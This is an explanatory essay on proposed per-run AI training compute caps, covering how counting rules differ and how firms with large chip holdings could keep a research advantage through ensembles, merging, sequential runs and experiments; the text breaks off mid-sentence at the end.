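# Per-run training caps and the research advantage of large AI chip holdings

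## What a per-run cap limits and what it leaves free

A per-run cap is a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. No major government has adopted such a cap, but several groups have proposed one, mostly to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task.

A cap on single training runs does not limit how many models a company trains, how many new methods it tests, or how much it uses its finished models. All of this takes specialised chips, and some companies own far more chips than others. A cap may therefore not put developers on an equal footing, even if it constrains all of them equally.

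### Compute, training and inference

Current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters by repeatedly running examples through the network, measuring the error in the results, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce it. The first stage, pretraining, uses a very large body of text and other data to give the model its general abilities. The next stage, post-training, includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to good grades.

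Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, such as answers to questions, without changing its parameters. Companies sell inference to customers and also use it themselves, for instance to write code or generate data for training other models.

Before a big training run, developers train small models to compare methods. They also use scaling laws, which are measured relationships between the size of a training run and the model's error, to extrapolate from small runs to large ones. These trials are technically training, but the resulting models aren't released. The final training run is the one that produces a released model. Research compute is all the compute a company uses to develop models, which covers trials, data generation and final training runs. Experiment compute is research compute minus the final training runs.

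Per-run caps are measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) defines a FLOP as a basic calculation between two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Compute is the number of FLOP that a task uses, while FLOP/s is the number that hardware performs each second. FLOP and FLOP/s are often confused because their names are similar, but they relate as kilometres do to kilometres per hour. A cap of 10^26 FLOP on a run limits the total number of operations but not how fast a developer performs them.

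Some documents use "compute" to mean hardware. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft that the campaigner Andrea Miotti co-wrote, defines it as the processing power and other electronic resources used to train, validate, deploy and run AI. A "compute cap" in that sense could apply to the chips a company holds, whereas a cap on FLOP per run does not.

### Thresholds and caps

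Laws that mention training compute have mostly used it as a threshold. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold may go ahead once it has met certain duties. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes the purpose as identifying potentially dangerous models for requirements such as reporting and evaluation. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, set one at 10^26 FLOP.

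Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described both thresholds as triggers for intensive testing. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) estimated that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single run, while many had spent more than $10 million. He therefore expected the EU's lower threshold to apply to more developers than its drafters had anticipated. But a company willing to do the extra testing and paperwork could still train a model with a hundred times the threshold amount of compute.

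A per-run cap forbids any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute, measured in FLOP. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the limit is set on compute. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but a developer learns that only after training, when a dangerous model may already exist. A developer can estimate training compute before the run starts, and an outsider can check it by monitoring the chips. MIRI concedes that compute is only a rough guide to ability, since better data and methods can make a smaller run produce the stronger model.

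Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, made one of the best-known proposals. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023; revised 2025) argues that governments should "close the gates" to superintelligence. Its policy chapter, *How to not build AGI*, proposes a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute that goes into any output of an AI model, and another of 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate at which a system computes its outputs during inference. The proposal also includes the more familiar reporting thresholds, set below these caps. Developers would have to report models that exceed either 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s.

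Aguirre's plan also regulates hardware, though it doesn't limit how many chips a company may own. Chips in any fast-linked cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, about a thousand H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) at full speed, would need regular permission from a remote overseer to keep computing. Research into better methods would stay legal, except for a few practices that Aguirre thinks it wise to forbid, such as building systems that improve themselves without human involvement. If better methods made the cap of 10^27 FLOP too generous, an international agency would lower it.

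The MIRI team's own draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's figure. It would limit post-training of models that predate the agreement to 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and the treaty's technical body could order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying abilities or behaviour. Smaller runs would need no approval. The technical body could also grant exceptions for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety evaluations.

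Developers already exceed these limits. The Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 3×10^24 FLOP to train its model V3, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. A run at their limit would cost about a million dollars. They argue that a cap on runs would not be enough on its own, because AI could still improve through better algorithms. Their draft would therefore also place all but the smallest chip clusters under monitoring and restrict research into better methods.

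*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and others at the campaign group ControlAI, is broader, and its executive summary contains no FLOP figure. The first of the plan's three phases aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. One condition, that no AI may improve another AI, directly affects research. When critics called this too onerous, the authors replied that it covers only systems "found" by mathematical optimisation, not ordinary human-written software. A reader pointed out that nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT, is found that way. The reader seems to be right, and if so the condition would restrict a good deal of everyday work inside AI companies. Another commenter thought the plan's main weakness was that regulating large data centres does little to stop improvements in algorithms.

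ControlAI gives figures in a separate brief for governments, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The brief would require a licence to train a model above 10^25 FLOP and another to operate a data centre above 10^17 FLOP/s, roughly a hundred H100s. These are thresholds rather than caps, because a developer could exceed either one by satisfying the regulator, though the conditions are much heavier than a duty to report. The brief also proposes outright prohibitions, including one on AIs that improve AIs, but these concern what systems do and apply at any size.

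### What counts as one run

Any cap in FLOP needs a rule for where a run begins and ends. Suppose a developer uses an older model to write part of a new model's training data, pretrains the new model, fine-tunes it a month later, and then puts it through reinforcement learning. Depending on the rule, this could count as one run, three runs, or three runs plus the inference used to write the data.

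The narrowest rule would count only pretraining compute toward the cap. Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend this in *Training Compute Thresholds* because the measured scaling laws describe pretraining and because they consider it impractical to keep measuring a model that developers keep modifying. They grant that later fine-tuning can raise a model's abilities significantly. They were writing about thresholds that select models for scrutiny, where an approximate count may be good enough. Under a hard cap, the same rule would give every developer a reason to move work from pretraining to stages that do not count.

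Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. This includes pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large automated searches that train many variants with different training settings. Developers could not reduce the count by switching to lower-precision arithmetic, because the draft counts either the operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

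The draft's definitions and its article on training contain no rule for adding up successive runs on one model. A developer might argue that pretraining a model with just under 10^24 FLOP and then post-training it with just under 10^23 FLOP counts as two lawful runs. An annex could settle this, and the draft leaves much of its detail to annexes. Generating data with an existing model changes no parameters, so on a literal reading it is not part of a training run.

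Aguirre's rule is the one that counts cumulative computation. Under the rule in *Keep the Future Human's* *Appendixes*, the total for any output includes every earlier computation that could have changed it. For a fine-tuned model, that means the original training, the fine-tuning, and the preparation of the fine-tuning data. For a distilled model, a smaller model that learns from the outputs of a larger one, it also includes the larger model's training. The count goes back only as far as the point where a human made a significant change to the input.

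A hypothetical case under a cap of 10^26 FLOP shows how much this choice matters. A developer generates training data with an older model, pretrains a new model partly on that data, and finishes with reinforcement learning.

| Step | FLOP | Pretraining only (Heim and Koessler) | Parameter updates (Scher and colleagues) | Whole causal chain (Keep the Future Human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the older model | 5×10^25 | no | no | yes |
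| Generating data with it | 3×10^25 | no | no | yes |
| Pretraining the new model | 6×10^25 | yes | yes | yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 2×10^25 | no | yes | yes |
| Total towards the new model | | 6×10^25 | 8×10^25 | 1.6×10^26 |

The new model is legal under the first two rules and illegal under the third. (The middle total assumes that pretraining and reinforcement learning compute are added together, which is the generous reading of the treaty draft.) Aguirre's rule also prevents developers from getting around a cap by training many models separately and having them work jointly on one answer, because all of the models' training compute would count towards that answer.

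However, if a developer trains several models and discards most of them based on human judgment, the discarded trials do not count towards the total for the model it keeps. Even the strictest of the three rules therefore leaves out most ordinary experimentation. If a program chose which model to keep, the discarded trials would presumably count, because a different result in any of them could have changed the choice. The treaty draft instead treats a large search over settings as a training run, whether a person or a program makes the choice.

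### Large and Small

Suppose two imaginary firms, Large and Small, are each limited to 10^26 FLOP per training run. Large has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and Small has 10,000. H100-equivalents measure AI chips by their peak speed relative to one H100, so a chip that is twice as fast counts as two.

The peak speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic is 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s. No chip sustains that through a real training run, because it spends time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. The share of peak speed that a developer actually gets is the utilisation. A figure of 40% is a reasonable assumption; Scher and colleagues call 50% "realistic but optimistic". A year has about 3.16×10^7 seconds, so one H100 yields

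9.89×10^14 × 0.4 × 3.16×10^7 ≈ 1.25×10^22 FLOP a year.

Large therefore has 1.25×10^28 FLOP a year, enough for 125 runs at the cap. Small has 1.25×10^26, enough for 1.25 runs.

Without the cap, Large could use a whole year of its computing on a single run 100 times larger than any Small could do. With the cap, the largest lawful run is the same size for both firms. Small needs all its chips for about 290 days to finish a run of that size, while Large could finish it in 90 days with about 32,500 chips, or about 3% of its holdings.

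Once each firm has done one run at the cap, Large has 1.24×10^28 FLOP left for the year and Small has 2.5×10^25. Large has a hundred times as many chips as Small, but about five hundred times as much spare compute. The exact ratio is sensitive to the assumed utilisation, because Small's spare compute is the small difference between its total for the year and the cap. At 50% utilisation, the ratio falls to a little under 280.

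The level of the cap also matters. At the treaty draft's 10^24 FLOP, Small could do 125 runs a year, each using less than 1% of its annual compute, while Large could do 12,500. At 10^27 FLOP, Small would need eight years for a single run, so the cap would not constrain it. A low cap lets small firms train at the permitted maximum, but it also frees nearly all of a big firm's chips for other work.

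Large can use the remainder to train up to 124 more models at the cap, all lawful if the cap applies to each model separately. It might train them for different specialities, or train many candidates and keep the best.

Large can also use its remaining compute for experiments. If a useful trial takes 1% of the cap, or 10^24 FLOP, Large has enough left for 12,400 trials in a year and Small has enough for 25. Large could then use methods from those trials in its next run at the cap, which would be no bigger than Small's but might produce a better model. A per-run cap alone would not prevent this, but the draft treaty would make it harder by requiring approval for trials of that size and restricting them to methods from an approved list.

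The last use is inference, for customers or inside the company. The treaty draft allows people to keep running models that predate it, including those above 10^24 FLOP. Controls on inference would need more invasive measures, according to the draft. Aguirre's speed limit applies to inference, but separately to each AI system. At 40% utilisation, all of Large's chips together deliver about 4×10^20 FLOP/s. Large could therefore run four systems at Aguirre's limit at once, provided they were not connected to one another, while all of Small's chips together would reach a twenty-fifth of the limit for one system.

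## Running many models at the cap

Several companies could already train dozens of models a year at the cap. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind about 1.6 million and Anthropic about 1.2 million, each with a wide margin of error. OpenAI seems to have used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training, and the rest to serve customers. If Large did the same, it could still train about 60 models a year at 10^26 FLOP each, while Small couldn't finish one.

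The value of the extra runs depends on how Large uses them. Keeping the best of a hundred attempts gains little, but training one model a hundred times in a row, with each run starting where the last one ended, is almost as good as having no cap. The obvious response is cumulative counting, in which the law adds up all the compute behind a finished system, as Aguirre's rule does, and applies the cap to the total. This works much better against some uses of the extra runs than against others.

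### Keeping the best run

Two runs with identical settings produce slightly different models, because chance decides the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. If the quality of a run follows a normal distribution, the best of n runs will on average lie this many standard deviations above the mean:

∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx,

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability that a single run scores below x.

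| Number of runs | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

Picking the best of ten runs gains 1.5 standard deviations over the mean. The next ninety runs add only one more, and the next nine hundred add 0.7, so a low cap shrinks Large's lead from selection. At the treaty draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP, Large could pick from 12,500 runs a year and Small from 125, and their best models would be about 3.9 and 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. At a cap of 10^26, Large would gain 2.6 standard deviations from selection and Small would gain nothing.

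A standard deviation seems to be a very small improvement when runs differ only by chance. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) trained a language model of 125 million parameters eight times with different random seeds. They measured perplexity, where lower is better and a score of 20 is equivalent to guessing the next word from 20 equally likely options. The average was 22.5 and the standard deviation 0.14, so the best of 100 such runs would score about 22.15. Their model of 350 million parameters, which took roughly twice the GPU time, scored 18.5. That improvement is more than ten times what picking the best of 100 smaller runs would have achieved.

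These were small models, and they may differ more in particular skills than in average perplexity. Runs with different recipes also vary more than runs with different seeds, but a firm can compare recipes with far less compute in small trial runs.

Selection also requires an accurate test of model quality. If test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the expected gain from choosing the best of 100 runs halves to about 1.25 standard deviations. With a perfect test, six runs would give the same gain.

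Aguirre's rule would not stop any of this, since it does not count discarded candidates when a person makes the choice. A stricter rule could count them, so that Large would have to fit all its candidates under one cap. A hundred runs at a hundredth of the size would give a much worse model than one full run. But the discarded runs leave no trace in the released model, so an inspector would need a record of everything the chips had done, and Large could always claim that the rejects were separate products. The stricter rule hardly seems worth the trouble for so small a gain.

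### Combining several models

Averaging models does more than picking among them. An ensemble is a group of separately trained models whose predictions a program averages at every step. It helps because the members make partly different mistakes. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, work this out for a simplified kind of model. For E models trained on the same data,

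expected error = shared error + (error of one model − shared error) / E.

Using ten members removes 90% of the second term, and adding ninety more removes only another 9%. More members never reduce the shared error, which includes any mistakes they all make because they learned from the same data.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examines how best to train a model when compute is unlimited but data is not, using only 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. A single model trained in the usual way got worse once it was too big or was trained on the same text too many times, because it began to memorise. Much stronger weight decay, a setting that discourages memorisation, prevented this. The loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, then fell steadily as the model grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43.

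As Kim and colleagues added more 300-million-parameter models to an ensemble, its loss approached 3.34, or 3.27 once they tuned the models for use in an ensemble. Just three of these models together beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. When both the number and the size of the models increased, the estimated limit was 3.17.

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one member, but Kim and colleagues used distillation to get most of the benefit from a single model. They had an eight-model ensemble generate text, mixed it with the original data, and trained a fresh 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. The ensemble's loss was 3.32, the best ordinary model of that size had 3.57, and the new model reached 3.36. It kept 83% of the ensemble's gain with an eighth of the compute needed to run it. Under a rule that covers only the new model's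 own training, the eight runs used to train the ensemble would not count.

All of this depends on data being scarce. Yang and colleagues also had scarce data, 100 million tokens repeated many times, when they found that four models reached a loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width at equal compute. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how scarce the data has to be. By its estimate, with U distinct tokens, two models become better than one when the compute budget exceeds about 1.4×10^4 × U^1.9 FLOP. Three become better at about 4.8×10^4 × U^1.9 FLOP, and beyond that the best number of models grows roughly in proportion to the budget.

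Large has about 10^28 FLOP a year. If it had only about 170 billion distinct tokens, this formula implies that its best use of that compute would be a hundred models of 10^26 FLOP each, so the cap would not hold it back. But an efficient run at 10^26 FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens under the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter. With that much data, Large would prefer one run of 10^28 FLOP to an ensemble of any size.

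This extrapolates the formula very far, since Baron and colleagues fitted it to corpora of at most 400 million tokens and tested it up to 10^20 FLOP, a millionth of the cap. Still, it seems right that the scarcer good data becomes, the less a per-run cap holds back a firm that has enough compute for many runs.

Good data is already scarce in some fields. Kim and colleagues also trained copies of an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. A single copy averaged 35.8% on three mathematics tests, and an ensemble of eight averaged 40.6%. The ensemble beat a copy trained in the standard way on the full 73 billion tokens, which averaged 39.2%.

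Where data is plentiful, the members can learn from different parts of it. Li and colleagues introduced branch-train-merge, which uses half the compute to train one "seed" model and then trains copies of it separately, each on a single domain such as court opinions or web text. The finished system estimates which domains a passage resembles and weights the copies' predictions accordingly.

With eight experts of 1.3 billion parameters each, the system scored a perplexity of 14.6 over 16 domains, against 16.3 for one ordinary model with the same training budget. As a control, the team trained eight copies on random eighths of the data, which together scored 18.9, worse than the single model. The gain therefore came from dividing the data by subject.

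The team then trained 64 experts of about 350 million parameters each. Together they matched a single 1.3-billion-parameter model that had taken 2.5 times as much GPU time as all 64 combined. This is the best evidence that many small runs can replace one much larger than any of them. But a bigger single model might have performed better with the same GPU time, so the factor of 2.5 may overstate the experts' advantage.

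A later, smaller experiment was less favourable. Kumaresan (2026), in *KALAVAI*, trained three copies of a 410-million-parameter model, one each on code, science and fiction, then trained a router, a small network that decides how much weight to give each copy. The combination had 7.7% lower loss than the best specialist but only 0.5% lower loss than one model trained on all three subjects with the same total compute. A single model of 1.4 billion parameters, slightly larger than the three specialists together, did better than the combination.

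Averaging the parameters themselves would give a single model that takes no more compute to run than one member. Averaging works only for models with a common ancestor. When Li and colleagues skipped the seed phase and averaged the resulting experts, perplexity rose into the thousands. Even with a seed phase, a plain average of the eight largest experts had a perplexity of 18.0 on the training domains, compared with 14.2 for an ordinary model. Weighting the average by each expert's relevance to the text lowered perplexity to 13.4, close to the full ensemble's 13.0.

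*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Wang, Gu et al., 2025) tested merging at larger scale, with 10,866 merged models built from nine specialists at each of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Merging more specialists lowered the loss towards a floor, and the gap to that floor shrank roughly as one over the number of specialists. Most of the gain came from the first five or six, and the floor depended on the size of the base model. The merged models came close to one model fine-tuned on all the subjects together, and merging took almost no extra compute. But the specialists were fine-tuned copies of one base model, so merging a hundred of them is no substitute for a larger pretraining run.

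*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) combines separately trained experts into one network. It averages some layers, keeps the others as separate experts behind a router, and fine-tunes the whole network. The result can be trained further like any other model, so a regulator would have to decide how much compute to count towards it.

Under Aguirre's rule, the seed, all the experts and the final fine-tuning count together toward the cap. An ensemble of a hundred models, each trained at the cap, would be far over the limit, as would a small model distilled from such an ensemble. Under the treaty draft, the ensemble's members would probably count as separate runs, and averaging their predictions would not count, since it changes no parameters.

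Cumulative counting would still allow combinations whose total training compute fits under one cap. A firm could spend 8×10^25 FLOP on a base model and 2×10^24 on each of nine specialists, then merge them, for a total of 9.8×10^25. Small could do this as well as Large. The rule also would not stop a customer from asking ten lawful models the same question and weighing the answers personally.

### One model for each field

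A firm can also keep its models separate and train each one for a different field. A general model has to divide one cap's worth of training among law, medicine, programming and everything else, while Large could use a full cap's worth on each field.

In experiments so far, specialist models have had a modest advantage over general ones. On their training domains, the single best-matching expert from Li and colleagues had a perplexity (lower is better) of 18.0 against 19.9 for the general model at 125 million parameters, and 13.8 against 14.2 at 1.3 billion. Each expert had used only about 56% of the general model's training compute, counting the shared seed. But the lead shrank from about 10% to 3% as the models grew. If that continued, specialists at 10^26 FLOP would have almost no advantage, though a trend from models this small is weak evidence.

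The gain is larger where the base model knows little. Kumaresan found that the model trained on everything did 4.3% worse on code and 3.1% worse on science than the routed specialists, but somewhat better on fiction. When he trained specialists for Tamil, Yoruba, Welsh and code, perplexity on Yoruba, which the base model handled badly, fell from 41.9 to 7.7.

Specialisation would matter much more under a law that permitted only narrow systems, or that banned large runs except for approved purposes, as the treaty draft would. There would be no lawful general model to compete with, and the number of fields a firm could enter would depend on how many runs it could carry out. Large could enter 125 fields a year and Small could enter one, but Small could train a model in its field as large as Large's. A hundred firms like Small, each in a different field, could together cover roughly as many fields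 as Large, which isn't true of a market where every firm sells a general model.

Cumulative counting barely affects a company that trains many specialist models, because each model has its own training history and stays under the cap. It's hard to see why a law that permits a medical model and a legal model should forbid one company from owning both. The case is harder when the company puts a router in front of the models and sells them as one product.

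Kumaresan found that choosing one specialist outright worked as well as blending them, so a product needn't combine any answers. If the customer picks the specialist from a menu, only that specialist's training contributed to the answer. If a trained router picks, Aguirre's rule would count the router's training too, and because the router in Kumaresan's design learns from the internal activity of every specialist, all the specialists' training would also count. The two products could give nearly identical answers, but the one with the menu would be legal while the one with the router might exceed the cap many times over, so a company would presumably offer the menu.

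### Starting each run from the last one

If the law counts each run separately, the simplest way around a cap is to stop a run at the limit, save the parameters, and start a new run from them. Ten consecutive runs of 10^26 FLOP on the same network amount to one run of 10^27 FLOP.

At 90 days and 32,500 chips per run, Large could complete four runs in a row in a year. With ten times as many chips per run, only a third of its holdings, it could complete about 40 if training sped up in proportion, though very large clusters fall somewhat short of that. Small needs about 290 days for each run. Running models one after another therefore gives Large back most of the advantage the cap was supposed to remove.

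Network size looks like an obstacle at first. In the standard formula that Baron and colleagues start from, the loss of a model with N parameters trained once through U tokens is

L = E + A/N^α + B/U^β,

where E is the part that no model can remove and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. Training the same network for longer reduces only the last term, so a network of the right size for 10^26 FLOP would gain less and less from each further run. But a developer who plans ten runs from the outset can simply start with a network of the right size for 10^27. It will be undertrained after the first run and about right after the tenth. Data is a more stubborn limit, because once the fresh text runs out, further runs on one network begin to memorise. At that point Large would do better to train a second network and average the two.

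Branch-train-merge already uses a milder form of succession. Li and colleagues trained their 64 experts in four batches and started each later expert from a weighted average of earlier ones. They expected later experts to need less training time as a result.

A new model can also be trained on an older one's outputs, without reusing its parameters. Kim and colleagues trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of real text and text generated by an earlier model of the same size and design. The new model outperformed the earlier one and roughly matched the estimated limit for a single model of any size, 3.43. This is surprising because the earlier model's text could add no information beyond what was in the original data. One explanation, which Kim and colleagues take from earlier theoretical work, is that this training in effect averages the new model with the old one.

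If so, a generation of this kind helps about as much as a second ensemble member. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) supports this reading, because an ensemble of such second-generation models had no better limit than an ensemble of ordinary ones. Rephrasing the original documents did lower the limit, by at least 0.12, so some generated text provides a gain that averaging cannot. Still, inheriting parameters looks like a far more dependable way to build on an earlier run, since it continues the same training.

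Cumulative counting is most effective here. Once a model has been trained with 10^26 FLOP, no further run, however short, may start from its parameters. An inspector with access to training logs could enforce this fairly well, because a network with random parameters starts out no better than random guessing and improves steeply, whereas an inherited one performs well from the first step. But a developer who uses the whole allowance on pretraining cannot later correct a fault by further training, so sensible developers would hold some back.

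Inheritance through text is much harder to police. Under Aguirre's rule, counting stops at the last significant change by a human, so a developer could hire people to edit the generated text and avoid counting the compute behind it. Developers would have a large financial stake in how much editing counts as significant. The ordinary web also now contains a lot of AI-written text, and the rule, read literally, could add the training compute of every chatbot whose answers someone had pasted into a forum to a new model's total. An exemption for public text would solve that, but a developer could then publish its old model's outputs before training on them.

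Even if the rule were perfectly enforced, Large could train more than a hundred models a year, each starting from random parameters with a new allowance of 10^26 FLOP. No model could inherit anything from the others, but the engineers training it would know what had gone wrong in earlier runs.

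## Experiments and better training methods

AI companies spend far more compute on experiments and other preparation than on training the models they release. Under a per-run cap, experiments would also be the main way to get a better base model, the model that comes out of pretraining.

### Where research compute goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on final training runs. The total comes from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 and journalists later saw. The documents included a projection for the last quarter and spread research costs over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two.

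Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced in the year to March 2025. The most expensive was GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI assumed took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of these ranges gives about $390 million. Even with every assumption at the top of its range, the run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on research compute.

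Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares this spending with estimates of what it cost to train the companies' released models.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
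|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu started from the FLOP behind each model and converted them into money:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

They assumed 15% to 35% utilisation for pretraining, lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, and the same range of chip prices as for GPT-4.5. Because research comes before release, they compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later. They then repeated the calculation 50,000 times with random values from these ranges.

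The error bars are wide for all three companies. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. This figure is somewhat too low because the total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. Z.ai's share is probably too high because its reported spending covers rented computing but not research on its own hardware.

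These figures are also shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers look for bugs. If final runs had twice the utilisation of everything else, their 9.6% share of OpenAI's spending would be about 17.5% of its FLOP, which is still a small part. Besides tests of new methods, the remainder includes generating data and training models that the companies never released, and the estimates do not separate these.

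Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the leaders should need fewer experiments, because they can copy what works. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude for use in training. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds.

Even without a cap, a company may prefer experiments to a bigger run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. It would have needed around half of them for three months to pretrain a model with 10^27 FLOP. He called using that many chips "pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI also needed them for experiments and inference. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

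A per-run cap therefore directly limits only a small part of research compute. Suppose Large uses half of its compute for research, devotes a tenth of that to final runs, and gets the same utilisation everywhere. That tenth is about 6×10^26 FLOP a year, enough for six models at the cap. The other 5.6×10^27 FLOP could go into experiments as before, provided no single trial exceeded the cap.

With the same proportions, Small's final run would have only 6×10^24 FLOP, a sixteenth of the cap, so the cap would not constrain it.

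### How an experiment sweep works

A method that works best in a small model may not work best in a large one, so developers test each method at several sizes (engineers call this a sweep) before they extrapolate with a scaling law.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older design that Transformers largely replaced after 2017.

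They began with the learning rate, which controls how much training adjusts the parameters at each step. A poor learning rate can make a good design look bad. They tried 8 learning rates at each of 11 model sizes, using only 5% of the text a full run would need. For each size, they fitted a parabola to the 8 losses and took its lowest point as the best learning rate. A line through the 11 best rates, on logarithmic scales, gave a suitable rate for any size. This took 88 short trials per design, or 352 for the two main designs and two variants.

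Next they fully trained about a dozen Transformers, of 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and about 15 LSTMs of similar sizes. They recorded the lowest loss that each design reached with each amount of compute C, and fitted the formula

loss = 1.9 + A / C^α,

where 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove. For the Transformer, A was 86.2 and α was 0.093. For the LSTM, A was 39.7 and α was 0.067. A larger α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. These formulas give the following losses:

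| Training compute (FLOP) | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 4.70 | 5.26 |
| 10^18 | 3.73 | 4.37 |
| 10^20 | 3.09 | 3.71 |

The first row is within the range of the experiments, and the other two rows are predictions. A developer planning a run of 10^20 FLOP would choose the Transformer without having trained either design at that size.

The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, Nvidia chips two generations older than the H100. That is at most 576 chip-hours, which Small's 10,000 chips provide in three and a half minutes. Either firm could easily run sweeps of this size, but they are too small to reliably guide a run of 10^26 FLOP.

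A more useful sweep might test each method in five training runs, each using three times as much compute as the last, with the largest at 1% of the cap. This takes about 1.5×10^24 FLOP per method. With the compute left after one run at the cap, Small could test 16 methods a year and Large about 8,300, though Large would also need researchers to think of the methods and interpret the results.

Large could then try the best methods at the full 10^26 FLOP instead of extrapolating from smaller runs. Without a cap, a developer can rarely do this, because its largest run takes too much compute for a full-scale trial beforehand. So a cap makes the biggest firms' experiments more accurate, while Small still has to extrapolate from trials a hundred times smaller than its final run.

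### Effective compute under a cap

Effective compute combines the size of a run with the quality of the methods:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency.

Efficiency is measured relative to a base year. If new methods need a sixth of the compute that the base year's methods needed to reach the same ability, efficiency is 6, and a run of 10^26 FLOP is worth 6×10^26 FLOP with the old methods. Once training runs reach a fixed cap, any further growth has to come from efficiency.

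Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate how fast efficiency has grown. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale of capability. GPT-4 has a score of 1.60 on this scale, GPT-4.5 has 2.09, and GPT-5 has 2.65. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods.

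To find k, they compared models of different sizes that one company had trained with the same methods. They had enough data for three generations of Meta's Llama models, which gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

The uncertainty is very large, mainly because k varies between the Llama generations. The first two generations imply annual gains of about 5 and 4 times, while Llama 3.1 implies 20. Across all three, the intervals run from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. When Ho and colleagues looked at models with the best methods for their size instead of the most capable models, their central estimate was 9.

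The central estimate is that models trained with constant compute would improve by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the most capable models when compute was also growing. On that estimate, freezing the size of training runs would slow progress by a little under half. Ho and colleagues give a range of 0.1 to 0.5 units, so the slowdown could be anywhere from a tenth to four-fifths.

Other estimates are lower. An earlier paper with the same lead author put the gain for language models from 2012 to 2023 at 2.8 times a year, and Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction of the same period gives 2.1. The differences matter a good deal for a cap. A limit of 10^26 FLOP makes Large's biggest run 100 times smaller. Better methods would restore that factor after:

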